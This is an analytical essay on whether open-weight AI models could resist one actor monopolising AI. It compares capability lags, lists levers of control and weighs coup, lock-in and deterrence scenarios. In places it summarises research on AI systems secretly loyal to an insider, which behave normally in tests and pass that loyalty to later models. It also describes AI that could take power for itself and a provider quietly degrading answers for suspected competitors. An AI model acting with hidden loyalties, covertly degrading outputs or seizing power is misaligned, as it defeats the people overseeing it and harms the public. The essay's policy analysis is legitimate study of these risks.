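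Tests that developers cannot see suggest a wider gap between open and closed models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview scored 90%. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 80%. PortBench is only one test, and it may favour skills that the closed models have.

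Hacking is the best-studied single skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had ranged from 6 to 10 months. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

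Later work puts the lag near the top of AISI's range. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

### The lead that nobody outside can measure

All these comparisons measure from a closed model's public release, but its developer can use it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5. Someone using an open model four months behind the public frontier would then have been almost eight months behind Anthropic's own staff.

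Developers of open models also hold them back before release, but that doesn't help people who can use only what is published.

Some results from unreleased models become public. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that "unreleased Claude models" had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some modern encryption, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. The attack doesn't threaten any system in use. A consolidator would have no reason to make such an announcement, so outsiders might not know how far behind they were.

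### If open releases stop

An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, 29 days later, because no stronger open model had appeared. If open releases stopped permanently, whether because of licensing rules, a chip shortage or a commercial decision, every open model's lag would keep growing this way.

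Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has been rising by about 15 points a year. A gap that starts at 8 points would be 8 + 15*t* points after *t* years.

| Years since the last open release | Gap in index points | Age of the frontier that the old models match | Comparable gap in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 months | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 |
| 1 | 23 | 16 months | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (24 points) |
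| 2 | 38 | 28 months | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (41 points) |
| 3 | 53 | 40 months | More than the frontier has gained since GPT-4 |

Two years without open releases would leave people almost as far behind as someone who still had only GPT-4, released in March 2023, when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026.

The gap after two years depends more on the leader's pace than on the starting gap. Mozilla counted a gap of five points on 1 September, and starting from that figure would give a gap of 35 points after two years. If the leader gained 10 points a year, the gap would be 28 points, and at 20 points a year it would be 48. A short pause would barely change it. Anthropic has put off the training run for its next leading model by six weeks or more to tighten security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Even if every leading developer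 did the same, a six-week delay would narrow the gap by less than two points.

We can check the calculation against Llama 3.1 405B. When Meta released it in July 2024, it scored about 128 and was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. If nobody had published an open model since, open models would trail GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167, by about 39 points.

People left with that Llama model would also have missed two changes in what AI can do. Seven weeks after its release, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In 2025, other models became able to carry out long programming jobs by themselves. Being only slightly behind when releases stopped would have done little to protect people from missing either change.

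Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new period of AI progress, open developers have taken about half as long to catch up as in the one before. But they did it by studying the leaders' products, working out the methods behind them and training on their answers. They could not do this if a leader kept its models to itself.

Releases might also stop in one country and continue elsewhere. On 3 December Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, roughly three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese releases ended but American companies kept publishing at that standard, users would have a one-time setback of about three months instead of falling further behind every year.

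### What an old model can still do

A saved model doesn't get worse, so a clinic that uses one to translate patients' letters will get translations as good in 2030 as in 2026, provided its hardware still works. AISI lists other advantages of open models: people can run them privately, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on a base that no provider can alter or withdraw. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who sell software-security testing, complain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that hosted models sometimes stop working well for security tasks without explanation, a change that can't happen to an open model on the user's own machine.

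Owners can also get more from an old model by letting it work longer. Lyptus Research measured how long human experts would need for hacking tasks that a model completes about half the time. Raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased that time from 3.1 hours to 10.5, The Decoder reports.

Extra time doesn't always make up for missing ability. An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, although it could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

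If a task needs an ability of 140 points on some scale, a saved model with 150 will still be able to do it in ten years. But if the task is to beat an opponent whose model improves by 15 points a year, the saved model's chance of winning falls every month. Translation usually needs only a fixed level of ability. Contests include defending a network against new attacks, being first to a discovery, winning an argument in front of an audience and outselling a competitor.

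The standard for an ordinary task can also rise. A small firm's old model may prepare a tax return well until the tax office switches to forms that only newer models can handle.

### Cheaper access and the leader's advantage

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs often don't close the gap by themselves. Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

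They distinguish two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spender moves ahead too, which they call the performance effect. They write performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on training and *f* describes how well money turns into performance. An improvement in *f* raises performance at every budget.

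Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a model's score. A university that spends $1 million gets a model with 100 points, and a company that spends $1 billion gets one with 130. Then better chips and methods make each dollar ten times as effective. The university now reaches 110, which used to cost $10 million, and the company reaches 140. The university has gained new capabilities but is still 30 points behind. If the company also spends ten times more, it reaches 150 and the gap grows to 40. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers have raised their spending much faster than others.

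The university can catch up if performance stops being useful beyond some level. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing by improving them. If the useful limit in the example were 140 points, the company would have to stop there, and three more tenfold improvements would let the university catch up.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, partly because leading developers have stopped publishing many of their methods. A consolidator could go much further and keep new chips and research to itself. The university would then stay at 100 points while the company rose to 140 or 150, and outsiders would lose the access effect altogether.

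Once open releases stopped, outsiders would also have to train any better model themselves, with whatever chips they had left.

### Many more copies

Even if everyone had the same model, the actor with more chips could run more copies of it. If a leader held 90% of the world's AI computing power and increased its stock 2.5-fold a year, while outsiders held the other 10% and got no new chips, the leader would have 56 times as much as the outsiders after two years.

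The leader could use the extra copies for research. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The work took three days and about a billion tokens, and cost roughly $100,000 at the company's prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. A home computer writing 50 tokens a second would need 231 days to produce a billion tokens. An actor with a billion dollars could run 10,000 such projects.

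Cheap open models make up for part of this. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one long hacking attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Opus. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 70 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97%. Repeated attempts wouldn't help if the model couldn't do the task at all. On the 32-step network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models of its time.

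The leader has to divide its chips between many uses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A shortage like that gives a leader that wants control another reason to withdraw hosted access, because cutting off customers frees computing power for its own work.

### Five uses of an old model

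The argument that open models restrain a dominant actor covers several activities, and ageing would not affect them equally.

| Activity | What an old model can keep doing | Where the leader's newer models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Checking official claims | Reading, translating and comparing documents | Detecting forged evidence |
| Organising | Letters, minutes, schedules, translation | Competing for public attention |
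| Cyber defence | Finding familiar kinds of flaws | Stopping attacks that newer models invent |
| Economic independence | Routine office work and public services | Competing for customers |
| Military resistance | Supply planning, repairs, translation | Fighting an opponent with better AI |

A journalist checking official claims can use an old model to add up the figures in a budget, compare a new law with the one it replaces, or translate a foreign court ruling. How hard these tasks are depends on the documents, and old models should still manage most of them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, so a leader has little room left to pull ahead on questions of that kind.

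Open models have more trouble with long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%, according to Mozilla. A user could give DeepSeek one chapter at a time, but might then miss a contradiction between chapters.

An old model would help a journalist much less against a government that used newer AI to forge evidence, since the model might not recognise a fake made by a system years ahead of it. The journalist would have to rely on witnesses, original records or a foreign newspaper whose reporters had seen the events.

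To organise, a tenants' group or a banned union needs to write leaflets, translate them, keep minutes and work out who can attend a meeting. Models that people can already run at home do these tasks well enough. Members also have to trust one another and avoid being caught, and a better model would help little with either.

Pilz and colleagues give entertainment as an example of a market where competitors fight over a fixed amount of audience attention, so even a small lead can bring outsized rewards. Political messages meant to win over the wider public compete for the same attention. A government with 56 times the computing power could hold a separate, tailored conversation with every citizen the group hoped to reach. The group's best response might be to send people door to door.

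Defenders have used open models against cyberattacks with some success. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

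Pedhapati and colleagues tested eight models on Fider, a small web application whose developers had recently fixed 15 security flaws. The fixes came out after the models' training data ended, so no model should have seen them. The open models found somewhat fewer of the flaws than the best closed models.

Finding a flaw in a small application is easier than building an attack on a well-defended program. CAISI also gave models 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the marks and Mythos Preview 57%. A defender searching with GLM-5.2 would probably miss attacks that a model like Mythos could build.

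AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models can carry out a new kind of attack, defenders with access to them can find and fix the flaws before open models catch up. But if the leader is hostile, the attacker has the new ability first and the defenders never catch up. Outsiders could still install fixes that others publish, if their software vendors keep serving them.

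Those fixes would have to be installed quickly, since a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Outsiders could attack the leader's offices the same way if those offices were slow to update. An old model can therefore remain dangerous to careless opponents for years.

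**Economic independence.** A country that kept its saved models and some chips could go on running a tax office, a hospital's appointment system or a school's translation service without asking anyone's permission, though it would need people to maintain the models and chips. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that organisations running their own models handle the hardware, security, updates and legal compliance themselves. It also reports that 73% of large companies have adopted closed models and 57% use open ones, which means many already use both.

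The quality of the open model people can use also depends on their hardware. By Mozilla's September figures, the strongest open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the strongest that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* says this gap is larger than the four months usually quoted, which is based on models running on hosted services. A country cut off from large data centres would start further behind than that figure suggests.

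Relying on an ageing open model would hurt exporters much sooner than public services. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test in which experts grade professional work, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. If clients bought only the better of two reports, a consultancy using K3 would lose nearly two in three contracts to an otherwise identical rival using Fable 5, even though its reports might be perfectly usable.

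Customers already pay for small advantages. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers received 96% of spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. A government could protect its firms at home with tariffs or a ban on foreign AI services, but it couldn't make customers abroad buy from those firms.

Relative strength matters most in military resistance. The side with better models could find targets sooner, break into more networks and adjust its plans faster. More chips would let it do this in many places at once. Its factories and weapons might matter even more than its AI. A weaker side could still use old models to plan supplies, translate intercepted messages and repair equipment. If it wanted only to make an occupation too hard to sustain, it wouldn't have to match the occupier's AI, but it would have to rely mainly on its people and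 weapons.

Some weapons may be an exception. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for poisonous agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where attack is so much easier than defence, an old model could remain a serious threat however far the leader moved ahead. A resistance movement that relied on this would be threatening to kill large numbers of civilians, and would give the consolidator its best justification for searching every home.

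## Could one actor use all these levers at once?

Searching every home is the slowest and most unpopular way to take AI from people. A consolidator would need home searches only for people whom every other measure had missed, and the number of those people depends on how well the other measures work together.

### Breaking one link

To run a model on their own machine, a person needs the weights, a working chip and electricity. If the model runs elsewhere, they also need a network and the host's consent. Losing any one of these ends their access. An actor seeking control therefore doesn't have to find a university's copy of Kimi K3 if it can take the university's chips, and it can cut off a household that only uses a hosted assistant through the host, without touching the household's computer.

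Cutting off a whole population is harder for the actor. For each user it wants to cut off, it has to block something that user needs for access, while anyone who loses a model can get another copy from someone who still has one.

Combining several measures should cut off more people than using one alone. Suppose a million people use unapproved AI, and each of three measures misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, all three miss only one person in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which leaves 1,000 people with access. But suppose 10,000 of the million keep a small model on an offline laptop that none of the three measures can reach. About 11,000 people then keep access, and a fourth measure that also can't reach offline laptops would still leave those 10,000.

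The measures overlap most on the largest users. The police can seize a data centre's chips, the grid operator can cut its electricity, an embargo can block its spare parts and a closed network can cut off its customers. Hardly any of this affects a laptop running a model locally. Even cutting off the power, which would also shut down the neighbours' refrigerators, would do little, since a laptop that draws 75 watts for an hour a day needs less than an hour of full sun on a 100-watt solar panel.

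### The levers compared

The times in the table are rough, because nobody has tried most of these measures on this scale.

| Lever | Speed | Reach | Whose help the consolidator needs | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing hosted accounts | Hours | The provider's users everywhere | The provider | Other providers, saved models |
| Clearing download sites | Days | Anyone without a saved copy | The sites' owners | Saved copies, file sharing |
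| Banning hosting and business use | Months to pass a law | Companies in the country | Legislators, courts, regulators | Private use, hosts abroad |
| Stopping new open releases | At once, with effects that grow over years | Everyone | A few developers or their governments | Models already public |
| Seizing data centres | Days to months | The consolidator's own territory | Police, owners, technicians | Small clusters, home computers, sites abroad |
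| Ending chip sales | At once, but existing chips last for years | Buyers everywhere | Chip designers and manufacturers | Chips already sold, smuggled chips, Chinese chips |
| Licences inside chips | Years to introduce, then as fast as they run out | Newer chips, wherever they are | Chip designers | Older chips |
| Closing the network | Hours | One country | Telecoms companies | Models on local machines |
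| Searching homes | Months to years | The consolidator's own territory | Police, informers, makers of operating systems | Offline users who tell nobody |

The levers that work within hours do not affect saved models, and the only lever aimed at saved models on home computers takes months or years.

An actor that used every lever on the same day would give people the least time to prepare, but many organisations would have to know the plan beforehand. If 50 companies and agencies took part and each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

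It could avoid that problem by going slowly. It might stop new open releases first, then put licences into new chips, and close accounts only when few people had a good alternative. Each step could have its own justification, such as preventing bioweapons or smuggling, and might provoke little opposition on its own. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, thinks AI is already drifting towards concentration without anyone planning it, through decisions, "many rational, most well-intentioned, and all compounding".

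### A government against its own residents

A government with leading AI developers and data centres in its territory can use almost every lever in the table. Within a day it could have providers close accounts and download sites remove models. Within months it could inspect every large data centre and make it too risky for companies to use unapproved AI. Most households would have only the assistants the government allowed. The people who kept unapproved AI would mostly be running small models offline, and the government could decide whether to search for them.

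A government without its own AI industry could also do much of this, but it would be giving up capable AI rather than keeping it for itself. Iran, for example, can cut its people off from foreign models without becoming a consolidator.

In a democracy, voters may stop the process before it gets that far. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress from the president's party, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's links with industry.

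The new majority could make officials publicly explain an order like the one against Fable 5. Reversing such an order would be harder, because the president can veto a new law. Voters who worry about AI also don't necessarily want wider access to it, and some may have voted for tighter control.

### A chip-controlling alliance against other countries

If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea agreed to deny AI to the rest of the world, they could close foreign users' accounts within hours and stop chip deliveries almost as fast, though they couldn't send police into other countries.

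The one-link argument also applies to chip production, because each of these countries dominates at least one stage of it. If the Netherlands left the alliance and sold its machines freely, outsiders would still lack access to Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory. So an embargo could survive some defections, at least until outsiders built substitutes.

But any member could stop supplies to the others. Washington couldn't keep multiplying its computing power if Taiwan refused to make the chips. An alliance like this is a group of governments that must keep agreeing, and the smaller members could demand access to the best AI in return for staying.

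Countries can also lose access without being anyone's enemy. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that the Commerce Department will add licensing requirements for AI exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion", meaning that someone might pass the technology on. None of the five is under a US arms embargo.

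A targeted country would keep its existing chips and saved models, but its share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

China is the largest gap in such an embargo, since it makes its own chips and publishes the strongest open models. But Beijing may restrict access to those models itself. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, as saying that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets that warrant tighter controls. Anthropic similarly restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations. If the United States and China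 each limited their best models to domestic users, a country like Brazil could lose access to both, even if Washington and Beijing had not agreed to act together.

### A company or faction without state authority

A company can withdraw its own models and make them harder to use for training other models, but it can't do this to anyone else's. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected that users weren't told, and Anthropic reversed course.

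Anthropic has since tried other ways to stop competitors from copying its models. Zhou reports that in October 2026 the company introduced a function called "preserved thinking", which restricts users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. This is a normal way to protect a product, and also one of the few ways a company can slow the open models that other developers train on its answers.

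A company that wanted to stop its former customers from going to a competitor would need a government's help, which it could get by persuading officials or taking control of them. Governments can also influence companies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board brought him back 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly, though the president has no formal say over who runs Nvidia.

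### Fewer people who can refuse

Most levers in the table depend on people who could refuse to help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and coups have failed when too many refused. If AI could do those jobs as well as people, a small group could seize power without persuading many others to go along.

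They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when that means breaking the law. Someone inside a developer could train a model to secretly serve them while behaving normally in tests, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helped to train. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than people at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

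A faction that succeeded in any of these ways would go from running a company that can close its own service to running a government with every lever in the table. It would also need less help to use each one, because loyal AI could run seized data centres, choose whom to search and watch the remaining officers. Stead and Hobbs add that heads of state have always had to keep generals, spy chiefs and senior officials on their side, because those people could remove them. A ruler served by loyal AI might not need their support.

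Davidson and colleagues propose that several independent bodies share the most powerful capabilities and that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Such sharing would be a kind of broad access, but mainly for institutions such as courts, legislatures and rival agencies. Millions of people with small models at home would do little to stop a coup by someone with exclusive use of much stronger ones.

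The plotters would also be in danger from the AI itself. After getting rid of the people who could refuse orders, they would have few people left to watch it. If it had goals that its makers hadn't intended, it could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it shouldn't reassure everyone else much.

### How long such an order could last

National Prohibition ended because Americans changed their minds and voted to repeal it. Other bans have ended when a ruler died or a new government took power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent changes like these for an extremely long time.

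Their argument starts with storage. People forget or reinterpret their founders' aims, but a computer can store an AI system's goals exactly and check them for errors. A single copy with a 1% chance per year of being altered would last about a century on average. Suppose an institution instead keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance, and restores them every year to the majority version. The majority goes wrong only if at least three copies change in the same year, which has a probability of about 10 × 0.01^3, or one in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance falls below one in two billion a year.

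AI systems built around those goals could then run the institution without ageing or losing interest. If nobody outside could defeat it either, nothing would be left to end it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

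The figures for stored copies apply only if errors are independent. A hacker or a fault in shared software could change all eleven copies at once. Storing a goal is also easier than applying it to situations nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could consult preserved AI systems with the founders' values, but those systems might judge badly in a world unlike the one they knew.

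The argument is strongest for an actor with no serious rivals. An actor like that could also choose to give everyone good AI forever. But if it took AI away, people couldn't expect a later government to give it back.

### Would rival states stop it?

Other powerful states have the most to lose from one actor's dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that these states would attack the leader's AI projects before it could dominate. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a threatening project. It could then secretly tamper with the training, hack data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them. If every state expected this, none would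 try for a monopoly.

The threat depends on noticing a project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised US officials in January 2025 because better methods had let its developers use less hardware. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to react, and spying on a laboratory to judge its progress looks much like spying to steal its work.

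False alarms would be hard to avoid, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to become dominant. If the state would lose *L* from the rival's dominance and *C* from attacking, including losses from retaliation, an attack looks worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, the state would attack as soon as *p* rose above 20%. About four in five attacks made at that point would hit projects that posed no such threat.

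Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead permanent, so states will threaten sabotage with or without a doctrine, and agreed rules could at least make the threats more predictable. Wildeford is more doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the threat works only if rivals can detect progress at some stage and stop it early enough to prevent AI smarter than people.

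Open releases help with detection because anyone can test a published Chinese model. Other governments therefore have a fair idea of what Chinese laboratories can do. If Chinese developers followed Alibaba and stopped publishing their best models, rivals would know less and would be more likely to miss threats or raise false alarms.

Sabotage by rivals would also do little for ordinary users. Rivals have no reason to risk a war over another government confiscating its own residents' computers, and they may be doing the same at home. An attack on a data centre could itself cut off millions of people who use models hosted there. Nuclear-armed states might prefer to divide control between themselves, as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft treaty.

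### The consolidator's own need for wide AI use

A government that takes AI away from businesses damages its own economy, more so the more they rely on AI. Washington already seems to take this into account. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models. That would discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

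This protects people who use AI in ways the government finds useful, but the government can allow AI for accounting and customer service while banning it for journalists and opposition parties. The protection would also weaken as AI improved. Barnett's argument relied on Amazon needing its customers' rent, but if AI agents could use the servers to do work worth more than that rent, Amazon could give up the rent and still make more money.

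Resistance is easier while the levers are incomplete. People can save copies of models and keep spare chips now, and foreign buyers can refuse chips with built-in licences. Employees at AI developers and chip companies can refuse to build some of the tools, as long as the companies still need their work. But resistance depends on people noticing what is happening, so a provider that gave some customers slightly worse answers each month might never provoke it.

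### Does timing decide the matter?

Stead and Hobbs distinguish three speeds at which one actor could gain control. A country or laboratory might build a lead gradually over years. A lead might open rapidly if AI began to speed up its own development in one place. Or control of existing systems might change hands instantly.

Voters, courts and rival states would have much less time to respond to a rapid lead than to a gradual one, and people would have much less time to save good models. If the lead grew rapidly, saved models would keep working but might matter little within months.

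The levers that already exist matter most in a sudden seizure of power. Whoever took over would inherit every chip register, approved list and signing key that earlier officials had created for other purposes. If most chips already had renewable licences, the new ruler wouldn't have to spend years introducing them.

Access spreads partly because training a model of a given quality takes less computation over time. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s, which could fit in a back room, would need about 200 years to train a model that takes 10^26 calculations today. If the computation needed for an equally good model keeps falling threefold a year, the same chips would need about seven years after three years of progress and ten months after five. This assumes that outsiders learn the better methods, which a consolidator would try to keep secret.

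Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader would benefit from the same methods. If its computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, its hardware advantage over the back room would be about 98 times larger after five years.

Both trends matter, for different reasons. The danger that somebody will build a weapon depends on how capable outsiders become, so it grows as training gets cheaper. The ability to resist a dominant actor depends, in most contests, on how far others trail the leader.

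### Protection or danger?

The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that wide access to AI is more dangerous than concentrated power. Advanced AI may help people make weapons that are cheap to build and almost impossible to defend against. For example, releasing two epidemics at once costs an attacker far less than preparing for several epidemics costs everyone else. Training keeps getting cheaper, so the longer governments let such abilities spread, the more intrusive any later control would have to be. The post predicts that the US and Chinese governments will take over the leading laboratories, then deny dangerous capabilities to others. Ordinary people would still use AI, but only in a form that a central authority had restricted.

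The contributor also suggests that people might live well under this arrangement. AI could create so much wealth that a few mildly generous rulers could support everyone with a tiny share of it. Rulers who wanted to take that away would have to fear the others' weapons, much as the United States has to fear North Korea's.

A commenter took almost the opposite view, arguing that people with unchecked power also want to dominate others, and that this desire is often stronger than their generosity. The commenter said rulers treated ordinary people better once firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so people should keep some power to threaten those above them. North Korea's weapons protect its government from foreigners, but its citizens have nothing similar to protect them from the government.

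The commenter argues persuasively that a permanent payment from a ruler would last only as long as the ruler's goodwill, since the people receiving it couldn't force the ruler to keep paying. But the comparison with firearms doesn't extend to the most dangerous weapons, because an engineered epidemic can't be aimed at an oppressor the way a gun can and would kill the rebels' own neighbours. The argument is much stronger for access to AI that helps people organise, expose lies or defend their computers than for access to AI that can design a biological virus.

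Hendrycks and colleagues take a position between the two. They want to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to stop any one state from monopolising the most advanced AI. Their approach might keep several powers in balance, but it would not help people whose own government turns against them.

Konwinski also takes misuse seriously, and proposes a research commons in which university and industry scientists would share leading models and large amounts of computing power. They could then find dangerous flaws without joining one of a few private companies. Konwinski concedes that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories. The commons would also need large data centres, which a government could seize as easily as anyone else's. It would be harder to shut down if several countries each hosted part of it and kept their own copies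 of the models.
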